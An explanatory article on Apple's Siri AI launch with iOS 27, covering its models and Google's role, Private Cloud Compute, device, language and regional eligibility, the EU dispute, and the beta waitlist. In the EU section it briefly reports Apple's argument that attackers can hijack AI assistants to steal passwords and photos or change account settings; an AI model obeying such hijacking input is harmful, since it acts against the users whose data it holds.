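# How Apple limited access to Siri AI at the iOS 27 launch

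## What Siri AI is and where its requests are processed

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the assistant that people talk or type to on Apple's phones, tablets, computers, watches and headsets. Apple released it on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, the new iPhone operating system, and the matching systems for its other devices. It is part of Apple Intelligence, a wider set of AI features that works only on newer hardware. Installing iOS 27 did not by itself give anyone Siri AI, and people who did get it could make only a limited number of demanding requests a day. That limit is closely related to where requests are processed. A phone can handle a simple request itself, such as setting a timer, but it has to send harder ones to a data centre.

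### What changed from the older Siri

The older Siri mainly handled short commands, such as opening an app or playing a song, while Siri AI can hold a conversation and take follow-up questions. Apple (2026) says the assistant can also search a user's own messages, emails and photos, an ability the company calls personal context understanding. A person can ask for the restaurant a friend recommended, for example, or the confirmation number in an old hotel email. Siri AI can also search the web, answer questions about what is on the screen, and carry out actions inside apps, such as drafting an email or editing and sharing photos.

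A single request can now contain several tasks. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* includes sample requests such as "What's the door code Sarah texted me?" and one for help planning five days in Lisbon. Users can also reopen past conversations or start new ones in a separate Siri app. The app syncs conversations through iCloud, Apple's online storage service, so users can start one on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone.

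Apple had promised part of this at its 2024 developer conference but did not deliver it on time. MacRumors reported that the company agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle a US class action over the delay. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) found that, in early testing, the finished assistant could answer complex questions and follow prompts with several steps.

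### The models and Google's part in them

Siri AI depends on generative models, programs that produce text, speech or images in response to a prompt. Apple calls its own the Apple Foundation Models, or AFM. The third generation, released in 2026, has five models. Two run on the user's device, and the other three run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests too demanding for the device. When Apple gives a model's size, it uses the number of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Models with more parameters generally need more memory and computing power.

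| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device (3 billion parameters) | General on-device work |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices (20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time) | Expressive voices, more accurate dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | Most server-side language work |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Making and editing images |
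| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Servers with NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that involve using other software tools |

Apple has gone to great lengths to run the Core Advanced model on the device rather than on its servers. A conventional model with 20 billion parameters would have to fit entirely in working memory, which is scarce on a phone. Apple instead stores the full model in flash storage, and the device loads only the parts suited to each prompt, occasionally changing the selection as it generates the answer. The most demanding requests still go to the servers. Apple's in-house graders rated AFM 3 Cloud Pro about 10 percent better than AFM 3 Cloud for overall satisfaction with text answers, and 14 percent better for understanding images, but these ratings compare only Apple's own models. In *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027*, Viticci called the models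 "quite bad" compared with the leading ones from other companies.

Google helped make the models, and its data centres house the machines that run one of them. Reporting has sometimes conflated these two roles.

Apple describes all five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's security and engineering teams add that the company used the technologies behind Google's "Gemini family of models". NVIDIA, which makes the chips in the Google Cloud servers, uses nearly the same words. Engadget is a little more specific, saying that Apple used Gemini models in the training. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* also describes the server models as Apple's own, refined with data from Google's most advanced models. According to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more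 capable'*, Apple's diagram of the system marked every model as joint work, and what Apple built alone was mostly the software above them.

The Next Web reported that the rebuilt Siri runs on a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters in Google Cloud. This can describe AFM 3 Cloud Pro at most, since Apple runs AFM 3 Cloud on its own chips. Apple's technical post doesn't give the size of any of the server models. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes Cloud Pro as custom-built for Apple hardware, but Apple optimised that model for NVIDIA's. Apple's engineers are the better authority on which chip runs which model. It is fair to say that Siri AI uses Gemini technology, but misleading to call it simply Gemini under another name.

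### Two requests, followed through the system

Speech recognition first turns a spoken request into text. A component that Apple calls the system orchestrator then builds a prompt from the text and routes it to a model on the device or on a server. The orchestrator can draw on two other components that work entirely on the device. The Spotlight index is a searchable catalogue of material from the user's apps, and the App Toolbox identifies app functions that might help with the request.

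A simple request such as "Set a timer for 3 minutes" stays on the device, where the phone recognises the words and starts the timer, according to All Things How. MacRumors notes that the older Siri has also been able to set timers and alarms without an internet connection since iOS 15.

Apple's example of a harder request, which Viticci quotes, asks Siri to "Text Mark the address for Annika's party" and tell him when to leave home to get there on time. The request doesn't include the party's address or start time. Going by the components Apple describes, Siri would have to find the invitation through the Spotlight index, get the address and time from it, estimate the journey time, work out when Mark should leave, write the message and pass it to the Messages app. The phone searches the index and finds the right app function. Connecting these steps requires the kind of reasoning for which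 the orchestrator contacts Private Cloud Compute. The phone sends only the data the task needs, and the servers return a result.

Apple calls a request like this an advanced request. It treats "Text Mark that Annika's party is at 123 Main Street", where the user has already looked up the address, as an everyday request. Both requests use the same app and produce much the same message, so a user cannot tell from the app alone which requests will count toward a limit.

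A single question can require more than one call to the servers. IT之家's *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (2026) reported that the technology blogger itspdfu, who examined a November test version of the iPhone software, found that a search for a bookshop open nearby contacted Private Cloud Compute twice. According to Apple, users can see the requests their device has sent to the servers by turning on the Apple Intelligence Report, a log in the privacy settings.

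### What Private Cloud Compute is

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run models too large for its devices while preserving the privacy of on-device processing. Apple sets five requirements for it. The servers must use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards (stateless computation). Technical controls, not just company policy, must enforce this. Nobody, including Apple's staff, may have privileged access to a machine while it is handling requests. An attacker must not be able to target a particular user, and outside researchers must be able to verify that the software meets these requirements.

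Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips. For AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple extended it to Google Cloud, the first time it had run in another company's data centres. Apple still controls the software on Google's hardware, and Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware in the system to guard against supply-chain tampering. In June, Apple acknowledged that the Google portion did not yet have every protection and said it would add the rest gradually over the summer.

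Apple collects some information about each request, such as its approximate size, the feature involved and how long the work took, but does not link this information to the user's Apple Account. A limit on each user's requests is therefore awkward to enforce, because Apple has to check the user's allowance without learning what they asked. It does this with single-use credentials called access tokens.

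### Why a server request costs Apple something

A request processed on the phone uses a processor and battery that the customer has already paid for. If a million people set timers at the same moment, their own phones handle the requests and Apple's costs barely change.

Server requests share a pool of machines. Each request takes up processor time and memory that others could have used, and a long draft or a task with several steps takes up more of both. Apple can add machines, but not quickly enough to meet a sudden surge in demand, so a surge means slower answers or refused requests. The machines also consume electricity, whether they belong to Apple or to Google. 9to5Mac concluded that free use with a cap and a paid tier for heavier users had always seemed likely, because server use costs Apple money that on-device processing avoids.

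Siri used server processing before Siri AI. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a February 2026 document about the older assistant, provided for sending some users' audio to Apple's servers. But recognising a short command takes much less computation than composing several paragraphs or planning a series of actions across apps, which Siri AI is meant to do.

Apple's explanations for the limits point to its servers but don't mention cost. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) attributed daily limits on some Apple Intelligence features to their reliance on "powerful server models". In a later support article, Apple listed Siri AI among these features and said the limits were meant to provide a "high-quality, reliable experience for everyone". It added that limits may vary with the complexity of a request and demand on the system, as one would expect if Apple were rationing shared servers.

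### The release, and what stood between users and the assistant

Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and gave developers the first beta the same day. A public beta followed in July. Apple set the release date at its iPhone event on 9 September, and iOS 27 came out on 14 September.

Apple announced in a newsroom headline that day that Siri AI "is here". Its release notes, reproduced in iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026), more cautiously described the new Siri as "rolling out to users", which was more accurate for many people who installed the update.

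To use Siri AI, iPhone owners first needed a 15 Pro or a later model that supports Apple Intelligence. The assistant launched in English, and Apple held it back in China and on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Users who met those conditions had to opt in to the beta in Settings and then join a waitlist, which Gotechtor had already described in the developer version. Once Apple turned the assistant on for them, they had a daily limit on advanced requests. The option of paying for a higher limit came last. Apple had said in June that most plans of iCloud+, its paid storage subscription, would bring increased access. *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026) reports that in November Apple tied the increases for Siri AI to the iOS 27.3 update.

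## Which devices, languages and countries qualified

Joining the waitlist did not give users access to Siri AI if their device, language or location was unsupported. Apple also set a minimum age of 13, according to Blake (2026) in *Siri AI Now Works in French and Four More Languages*.

### iOS 27 reached far more phones than Siri AI did

iOS 27 runs on phones going back to the iPhone 11, but Siri AI is available only on those that support Apple Intelligence, according to Engadget's *Only these iPhone models are getting the new Siri AI this fall*. The oldest phones that qualify are the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max. Owners of the iPhone 15, the 15 Plus, and the iPhone 11, 12, 13 and 14 families can install the update, but they keep the older Siri. Engadget says a phone qualifies if its Settings app has a section called "Apple Intelligence & Siri".

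Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Anurag Rana estimates that more than half of iPhones do not support Apple Intelligence, according to TechRepublic's *Siri AI Supported Devices*. If that is right, most iPhone owners needed a new phone to use Siri AI, even if they met Apple's other conditions.

The phones that do run Siri AI differ much less from one another. According to iThinkDifferent's *Siri AI on iOS 27*, nearly all of them get the same core assistant, and only two features require newer hardware: customisation of Siri's more expressive voices and an improved dictation engine. Both need 12 GB of unified memory, which is working memory that a chip's processor and graphics share. Of Apple's 2025 phones, the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max have that much. The standard iPhone 17 has 8 GB and lacks both features, so its version of Siri AI is much the same as the iPhone 15 Pro's.

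These two features are the main uses of AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger of Apple's two on-device language models. Cult of Mac also reports that the iPhone Air and 17 Pro have larger on-device models and the more customisable voice.

### The compatibility list

MacRumors' *Apple Says New Siri is Compatible With These iPhones, iPads, and Macs* (2026) listed twelve compatible iPhones in June. Apple has since added newer products in a support article on Apple Intelligence. The right-hand column below comes from that article's separate storage requirements for the most capable devices.

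| Product | Runs Siri AI | In Apple's higher hardware tier |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max; all iPhone 16 models and later, including the 16e, 17e, Air and Duo | iPhone Air, iPhone Duo, iPhone 17 Pro models and later |
| iPad | iPad Pro and iPad Air with M1 or later; iPad mini with A17 Pro or A20 Pro | M4 or later, with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Mac | M1 or later; MacBook Neo with A18 Pro | M3 or later, with at least 12 GB of memory |
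| Vision Pro | All models (M2 or later) | M5 model |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, and SE 3, when paired with a qualifying iPhone | None |

Apple names iPhones by model and gives no chip or memory figure for the basic requirement. Its June list includes the words "or later", so the iPhone Duo and the iPhone 18 Pro series also qualify. Apple launched both after publishing the list, at the September event where it set the date for iOS 27, as the Free Press Journal (2026) reported.

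An iPad's eligibility depends on its chip. Only M-series iPads and two versions of the iPad mini qualify, so Engadget's statement that iPads "powered by Apple silicon" would get the assistant is too broad. The 2024 mini qualifies because it uses the same chip as the iPhone 15 Pro. The basic model, sold as the iPad, does not qualify.

MacTrast's *Apple Announces Date for Public Release of Upcoming Software Updates* (2026) reports that macOS 27 itself needs an M1 chip or newer, so any Mac that can install the update can also run Siri AI. The MacBook Neo also qualifies, although it has an A18 Pro, the chip from the iPhone 16 Pro, instead of an M-series chip. HotHardware's *Will Your Apple Device Run Siri AI?* lists an M1 Max as the minimum for the Mac Studio and an M2 Ultra for the Mac Pro. Those are the first Apple chips that these machines used, so the minimums are no stricter than the M1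 rule.

It is harder to tell which iPads and Macs qualify for the higher tier than which phones do, because Apple sets a minimum for both chip and memory. An M2 MacBook with 24 GB of memory doesn't qualify because its chip is below the minimum, even though it has twice the required memory. An M4 iPad with 8 GB meets the chip requirement but has too little memory.

An Apple Watch qualifies only if it is paired with an iPhone that also qualifies. A Series 9 is new enough, for example, but does not qualify when paired with an iPhone 14. Some features also work only when the iPhone is nearby. HotHardware noticed that Apple had left the watch out of its main compatibility list in June and mentioned it only in the press release.

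Apple also asks for up to 14 GB of free storage on devices in the higher tier, up to 8 GB on other qualifying iPhones, iPads, Macs and Vision Pros, and up to 1.5 GB on a watch. The larger on-device model probably takes up the extra 6 GB, though Apple does not explain the difference. Apple Intelligence may temporarily need more space during and shortly after a software update, while the device downloads new models and removes old ones.

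### English first, then five more languages

Siri AI launched only in English, although Apple Intelligence supports sixteen languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. A French or Japanese speaker with a new iPhone could use Apple's AI features, such as notification summaries and photo search, but would still have the older Siri.

Apple requires the device language and the Siri language to be the same supported language, so setting Siri to English on a phone set to German does not work. A bilingual user could switch both to English, but that would also change every menu on the phone. Apple warns that after a change of Siri language, Apple Intelligence may be unavailable until the new language has downloaded and matches the device language.

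Apple announced the first expansion before iOS 27 was out. According to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*, the company promised those five languages for October at its 9 September event. It released them on 26 October with iOS 27.2 and the matching updates for its other devices. In a notice quoted in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026), Apple promised to add traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year.

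That left six Apple Intelligence languages with no date for Siri AI: Danish, Dutch, German, Italian, Swedish and simplified Chinese. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI*, pointed out to German readers that their language was still missing after the October update. Apple has not explained the order, but most speakers of these six languages live in the EU or mainland China, where it does not offer Siri AI on the iPhone anyway. French, Spanish and Portuguese are also EU languages, but they have many speakers in countries such as Canada, Mexico and Brazil. Apple would have had little reason to hurry with a language like Danish, though this may not be why it chose that order.

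Apple announced each language without naming national varieties. Blake, writing for Canadian readers, noted that the company listed only "French", not Canadian French, and that Apple warned some features might not be available in every region or language. Apple lists fewer Apple Intelligence languages for the Vision Pro than for its other devices. Portuguese is not among them, so it is unclear whether Portuguese-speaking owners gained Siri AI on the headset in October.

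### Mainland China

Apple did not offer Siri AI in mainland China, where the rest of Apple Intelligence is also unavailable. In the June terms, Apple attributed this to local regulatory requirements it was still working through, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Details Siri AI Rollout, Beta Access and Regional Restrictions* (2026).

The restrictions for mainland China depend on where the owner bought the device. Apple says Apple Intelligence does not currently work on devices bought in mainland China, and it makes no exception for owners who take them abroad, so someone who moves from Shanghai to Texas with a Chinese iPhone apparently cannot use the features there. On a device bought elsewhere, Apple blocks the features only if the owner is in mainland China and their Apple Account is also registered there. An American visiting Shanghai with a phone from home and a US account can therefore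 keep using Apple Intelligence.

The launch of Apple Intelligence in China would not automatically bring Siri AI. Apple says existing devices will be able to turn on a "core set" of Apple Intelligence features once these become available there, but new features will have to wait while it deals with regulators. It gives no date for either.

### The European Union

In the EU, Apple offered Siri AI on the Mac and Vision Pro but not on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. The rest of Apple Intelligence was largely unaffected. EU iPhones and iPads still got the new photo-editing tools, the redesigned Image Playground for making pictures, and the AI features in Safari.

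Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) says EU users could not have Siri AI on the watch, because a watch must be paired with an iPhone that has Siri AI, and EU iPhones would not have it. iPhone in Canada's summary of the June terms, from the same day, had included the watch among the devices on which EU users could have Siri AI.

Apple said EU phones and tablets would also lack other features, including the separate Siri app, the new writing tools and an expanded version of Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera or screen shows. Developers based in the EU could not test how their iPhone, iPad and watch apps worked with Siri AI, even if most of their customers lived elsewhere.

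#### Apple's case against the Digital Markets Act

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law meant to stop the largest technology companies from using their control of a platform to shut out competitors. Its duties apply to particular platforms that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. These include iOS and iPadOS but not macOS, which would explain why Mac users in the EU could use the assistant.

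Siri AI is useful largely because it can read a person's messages and files and act in other apps. According to Apple, EU regulators held that the company would have to give any rival assistant the same kind of access as soon as Siri AI became available in the EU. Apple called this an "extreme interpretation" of the law and argued that outside assistants could then send messages, make purchases and open files without the user being able to see and control what they were doing. It added that security researchers had already shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos or change account settings.

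Apple said it had offered a system called Trusted System Agent, which would sit between a rival assistant and the phone and give the assistant access to the same capabilities as Siri AI under Apple's protections. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) describes the proposal as limiting the data that assistants could reach. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the new system gradually over the following 18 months. Apple said the Commission rejected this and every other proposal the company made.

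The timing is the weak point in Apple's offer. Siri AI would have been available while competitors waited up to a year and a half for equivalent access, and the DMA is supposed to prevent that kind of head start. The security concern is more persuasive, but it applies to any assistant with so much access to a phone, including Apple's own. Apple's case therefore depends on its safeguards being better than those a rival would have without Trusted System Agent.

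#### The Commission's answer

The Commission replied the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that the DMA did not stop the company from launching new products in the EU, the US radio station WOKV reported. According to Geo.tv (2026), the Commission's position was that it was up to Apple to make products that follow the rules.

Regnier's answer and Apple's complaint are compatible. The DMA does not forbid Siri AI, and Apple's detailed argument was about the access it would have to give competitors if it launched the assistant. Apple chose to withhold Siri AI rather than accept the Commission's conditions. It is unclear from the public exchange whether those conditions were as sweeping as Apple described, because Regnier addressed only whether Apple could launch.

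mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) is more suspicious of Apple. Its author, Oliver Schwuchow, called the DMA a pretext and argued that Apple could have released Siri AI in the EU without some of its features, as Google does with its Gemini assistant. Schwuchow suspected that the real problem was an unfinished product that still lacked many languages.

Missing languages cannot fully explain why Apple blocked Siri AI on iPhones in the EU. Apple released it on Macs there and could have offered the same English version on iPhones. In October Apple added French, Spanish and Portuguese but still blocked Siri AI on iPhones in France, Spain and Portugal. Schwuchow's point about a reduced version is harder to dismiss, because Apple did not say in its statement whether it had considered one.

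#### What changed after June

Apple and the European Commission soon sounded friendlier. In June, Apple had accused regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively". On 30 June its chief executive, Tim Cook, held a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, which *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported as constructive. In its October language update, Apple said it was "working constructively with the EU" to find a way forward, and confirmed that Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU.

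According to mobiFlip in early November, the journalist Malte Kirchner said on a podcast that the situation was more hopeful than Apple's wording suggested, based on what he had heard at an Apple event. Schwuchow thought an agreement over alternative app stores had helped, and guessed that Siri AI would reach EU phones with iOS 27.5 in spring 2027. Apple announced no further changes to the languages or countries in its newsroom entries on Apple Intelligence up to 13 November.

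### How the rules applied to four users

Someone in Texas with an iPhone 14 can install iOS 27, and the phone's language and location both qualify. But the phone does not support Apple Intelligence, so no change of settings will give them Siri AI. If they also own an M1 MacBook Air, they can get Siri AI on the laptop.

An iPhone 15 Pro qualified if the phone and Siri were both set to English and there was enough free storage. Its owner could opt in on 14 September and join the waitlist. The assistant has the same core abilities on this phone as on an iPhone 17 Pro, but without the customisable voice or improved dictation.

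An iPhone 17 Pro owner in Paris cannot use Siri AI on the phone, even though it is in Apple's higher hardware tier. They can use it on a Mac with an M1 chip or newer. They had to set the Mac to English at launch, but have been able to use French since macOS 27.2. They cannot continue a Mac conversation in the Siri app on their iPhone, because Apple withheld the app from EU phones as well. They cannot use Siri AI on an Apple Watch either.

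Apple does not explain how it applies the Siri AI rule to visitors, such as the Texan taking the iPhone 15 Pro to Paris for a week. It says that Apple Intelligence continues to work when people travel, and it describes the features available to users "based in the EU", which suggests that residence matters more than a short visit. But its June statement refers to "users in the EU", which could include visitors.

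On 14 September, someone in Mexico with a new enough iPhone set to Spanish could get Siri AI only by switching both the phone and Siri to English. After 26 October, they could install iOS 27.2 and use Siri AI in Spanish. Apple did not specify Mexican Spanish in its announcement, but it did not limit the new support to Spain either. For voicemail summaries, another Apple Intelligence feature, Apple names Mexico, Spain and the United States separately.

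## The opt-in beta and the waitlist

People who met all these conditions still had the older Siri after installing iOS 27. Apple labeled Siri AI a beta, meaning that it did not consider the assistant finished, and left users to turn it on in Settings. At first, users who opted in also had to wait on a waitlist before they got access. In November Apple stopped using the waitlist routinely but kept the beta label and the opt-in, although some reports before the launch had treated the waitlist as a consequence of the label.

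### A beta inside a finished operating system

Apple released the finished version of iOS 27 in September, but Siri AI remained a beta inside it. A beta is usually a test version of a whole program, like the version of iOS 27 that developers and members of the public chose to install over the summer.

In its June announcement, Apple (2026) said the new features would reach users "as a beta" later in the year. Just before that, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Apple was using the words "beta" and "preview" internally. MacRumors (*iOS 27*, 2026) took this to mean that Apple would not market the assistant as finished software. On 9 September, Apple confirmed that the beta label would stay for the public release, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026).

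iGeeksBlog's *Siri AI not showing on your iPhone?* explained that the beta label meant Apple could keep changing the feature, its availability and how individual abilities worked. The label didn't require anyone to join a test programme or install test software. In June, one MacRumors reader had already complained about "'beta' features in a production software".

MacRumors pointed out that the first Siri, released in 2011, carried a beta label for two years. If Siri AI kept the label for as long, it would stay in beta until the autumn of 2028. In *When Will iOS 27’s New Siri AI Features Arrive?* (2026), iDrop News expected the label to last until Apple felt the assistant was ready.

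Apple still labelled the assistant a beta in early November. The button for turning it on read "Try Siri AI (Beta)", according to Vegvari's *Apple Removes Siri AI Waitlist in iOS 27, Making Access Easier* (2026). Apple also used the label in its support article on Apple Intelligence. On 9 November the Japanese site Danshi Hack still described the assistant as a beta in *Siri AIの順番待ちリスト、原則廃止に* (2026).

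### Opting in, step by step

Users could request access in the Settings app's Siri section, which iDrop News thought Apple had renamed from "Apple Intelligence & Siri". PhoneArena's *Want the new Siri AI?* describes a "Try New Siri" option that opened a screen about the assistant's new abilities, with a blue "Join Waitlist" button at the bottom. iGeeksBlog lists one more tap, on "Continue", to confirm. The entry in Settings then changed to "Joined Waitlist", according to 9to5Mac, or "Joined Waiting List", according to iGeeksBlog.

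Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* says users see a prompt to enable Siri AI after they update. Anyone who declines can turn it on later in Settings.

After joining the waitlist, the user could only wait for a notification. The phone downloaded the models it needed only after Apple approved the request. iPhone in Canada's *Downloaded the iOS 27 Beta?* (2026) described this approval as manual, probably not literally, since Apple is unlikely to have had staff examine each request. According to iGeeksBlog, the download then ran in the background, and the new assistant appeared when the download finished.

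The change was easy to see. The older Siri puts a glowing border around the screen, while Siri AI appears in the Dynamic Island, the black area around the front camera, with a field for typing or speaking a request. The separate Siri app also appears, and the Camera app gets a Siri tab for questions about whatever is in view.

By November the button led to a slightly different sequence. Users chose a voice, trained the phone to recognise their own, and reviewed their privacy settings. The download then normally began at once.

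### Which Siri answered in the meantime

Until Apple let them in, people on the waitlist had the same Siri as those who had never opted in. iDrop News found it virtually identical to the one in iOS 26. TechRadar's *Got iOS 27 but can't find the new Siri?*, published the day after the release, reported that when people tried to hold a conversation with Siri, it would try to pass them on to OpenAI's ChatGPT or show web links instead of answering.

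The waitlist did not apply to the rest of Apple Intelligence. Apple says the other new features become available automatically on eligible devices with the 27.0 updates, so people waiting for Siri AI could already use the new photo-editing tools or have Safari sort their tabs by topic. People without Siri AI's writing tools could keep using the earlier Writing Tools. Some of the automatic features have daily limits, so even someone who never opted in to Siri AI could reach one.

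Clearing the waitlist did not always give testers the new Siri. In *iPhone 16 Pro failing to install new Siri Beta*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a tester reported being stuck for more than 48 hours on the message "Adding support for Siri is in progress". Meanwhile, the phone had reverted to the Siri from before Apple Intelligence. Turning Siri off and on again restored the 2024 version, but not the new one.

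Others had similar trouble. A developer in *Accessing Siri AI on iOS 27 beta 1* saw the waitlist status disappear and went through the "Try New Siri" steps, but the Siri app did not install. In *I need Siri ai*, an iPhone 17 Pro owner got past the waitlist and saw "Siri (Beta)" in Settings, but the old Siri still answered.

Download size cannot explain a two-day delay. MacRumors forum member pdfu put the model data at more than 10 GB per device. At 50 megabits per second, a modest home connection, 10 GB takes about 27 minutes. The phone or Apple's servers must have caused the delay, and people who saw only the old Siri could easily have mistaken a failed installation for a long wait.

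### The waitlist of 2024

Apple had used a waitlist two years earlier for the first Apple Intelligence features in iOS 18.1. 9to5Mac found the steps for joining the two waitlists very similar. iDrop News' *You May Need to Wait in Line for iOS 27’s New Siri* says Apple also used a waitlist with iOS 18.2, and that Gurman mentioned these precedents when he said the new Siri might have one.

The 2024 waitlist covered more features. According to iDownloadBlog's *How to get Apple Intelligence and new Siri animation on your iPhone*, people joined it to get Apple Intelligence itself, which then included the first Writing Tools, a Focus mode that reduces interruptions and a new look for Siri. By 2026, Apple was giving all eligible users the other features and making them wait only for the assistant.

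But the 2024 waitlist seems to have moved faster. In *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist*, another thread on Apple's forum, one tester remembered getting in within a couple of hours in 2024 and had now been waiting for about 26. A second tester remembered waiting around two hours in 2024 and had already waited five this time. On 8 June MacRumors' *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* had suggested that some of the first developers to update might wait only hours, and some did.

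### How long testers waited

Apple's June announcement said the features were available for developer testing "starting today", and some testers expected immediate access. In *Siri Waitlisted Come On*, a developer still waiting after nearly 48 hours said they had phoned Apple's developer support, which passed them to AppleCare, the company's customer support service, which in turn suggested calling developer support.

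Individual reports from the beta period describe waits of less than an hour to 12 days. The shortest wait in the table below comes from PhoneArena's *Don't expect instant access to Siri AI when stable iOS 27 drops* (2026), and the others come from Apple's forum, including the threads *I’ve been waiting for Siri AI for 48 hours* and *Siri waitlist*.

| Report | Time since joining | Status when reported |
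|---|---|---|
| PhoneArena's writer | Less than 1 hour | Admitted |
| Tester in *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* | About 48 hours | Admitted |
| Tester in *I’ve been waiting for Siri AI for 48 hours* | Nearly 72 hours | Still waiting |
| Later tester in *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* | About a week | Still waiting |
| Mac user in *Siri waitlist* | 12 days | Still waiting |

The last three figures are minimums, because those testers were still waiting when they posted. The forum posts also make the typical wait look longer than it was, since people who got in after an hour had little reason to start a thread about it. One developer whose devices were all still on the waitlist wrote that most developers they knew already had access.

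Some of the complaints are hard to use as evidence. One tester in *Siri waitlist* wrote that they had been waiting for over a week, but said in the next sentence that they had joined 48 hours before. Another said that many people had signed up months earlier but gave no dates, and nobody else in the thread reported waiting more than 12 days.

News outlets reported different maximum waits. Engadget put the range at a few minutes to a few days, while MacRumors wrote that some people had waited up to a week. eWeek's *Apple’s AI-Powered Siri Could Launch With a Waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) gave roughly one to two weeks for some testers. When the public beta came out in July, Gizmodo judged from Reddit posts that developers had been waiting up to almost two weeks. The Mac user's report of a 12-day wait makes the higher estimates more believable, at least for the unluckiest testers.

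### How the admission rate sets the wait

A person's wait depends on how many people are ahead of them and how many Apple admits each day. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 700,000 people join the moment the waitlist opens and another 40,000 join each day after that. Apple admits 100,000 people a day, in the order they joined. The wait in days is then the number of people ahead divided by 100,000.

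| Days since opening | People in the queue (invented) | Wait for someone joining then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700,000 | 7 days |
| 5 | 400,000 | 4 days |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 day |
| 12 | 0 | None |

Each day 100,000 people leave the queue and 40,000 join it, so it shrinks by 60,000 a day and is empty on the twelfth day. From then on newcomers get in immediately, even though Apple has not added machines or raised the number of people it admits each day. If 100,000 people joined each day, the queue would stay the same length and each newcomer would wait a week.

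If Apple admitted 200,000 people a day, the last person from the opening rush would wait three and a half days instead of seven. A surge in demand would lengthen the wait. For example, if support for a new language brought in 300,000 people at once after the queue had emptied, the last of them would wait three days at the original rate.

### Theories about who got in first

Testers complained that they could not see their place in the queue or find out how Apple chose whom to admit. They came up with several explanations of their own.

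Many people suspected that the wait was caused by indexing, which makes the owner's files and messages searchable for Siri. Indexing can take days after a major update, and several people in *Siri waitlist* reported that their phones were still indexing after four days in the queue. But the two would often overlap even if indexing didn't cause the wait, because both started when people installed the beta.

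Other reports count against this theory. In *Siri Waitlisted Come On*, a developer was still waiting on a phone that had finished indexing. A tester in *I've been waiting for Siri AI for 48 hours* had noticed no indexing and was still in the queue after 52 hours. Finishing the index was not enough to get someone in, but it could still have been required. A case of someone Apple admitted while their phone was still indexing would rule that out. Two testers who had got in said indexing made no difference, but neither mentioned whether their own phone had finished. pdfu also described indexing and the waitlist as separate processes.

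*Siri AI - waitlist*, also on Apple's forum, suggests that newer devices got in first because they finished indexing sooner. But the same post undermines that explanation by saying that older devices such as the iPhone 15 Pro had to wait even after they had finished. In *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist*, two owners of an iPhone 17 Pro Max, then among Apple's newest phones, reported long waits and still had no access. Apple may have given newer devices some preference, but it did not let them all in first.

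Better evidence suggests that joining early helped. PhoneArena's writer installed the beta as soon as Apple's keynote ended and got access within an hour. BGR's *How To Get Siri AI In The iOS 27 Public Beta* says that most developers who received the assistant had downloaded the beta within the first 30 minutes. A frustrated developer in *Siri Waitlisted Come On* put the cut-off at 10 minutes.

Several testers objected that people who joined after them had got in sooner, which could mean that the later joiners had a shorter wait or that they were admitted first. A shorter wait is not evidence of queue-jumping. In the invented example, Apple admits everyone strictly in order, yet someone who joins on day 10 waits one day and someone at the back of the opening rush waits seven. It would be evidence of queue-jumping if a later joiner got in while people who had joined earlier were still waiting,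 and *Siri AI - waitlist* seems to describe this second case.

If that happened, Apple was not using a single first-come, first-served queue. Some testers thought it was choosing people at random. If Apple drew at random from the 700,000 people in the example's opening rush and nobody else joined, the average wait would stay the same, but someone who signed up in the first minute could be among the last to get in. Separate queues for different regions or devices would look much the same to testers, who could see only their own result and a few other people's.

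The reports best fit the idea that Apple admitted people in waves. The tester who started the thread *Wait Time for Siri AI waitlist* described a first wave of approvals that had ended about four hours after the keynote, and asked whether anyone had got in since. The accepted answer came from a tester who had joined the waitlist about 90 minutes after the keynote and got in some 48 hours later. They thought others who joined on the first day should be getting approved at about the same time. If Apple did use waves, early joiners would have had an advantage in the first one, but two people who signed up minutes apart could have landed in different waves and waited very different lengths of time.

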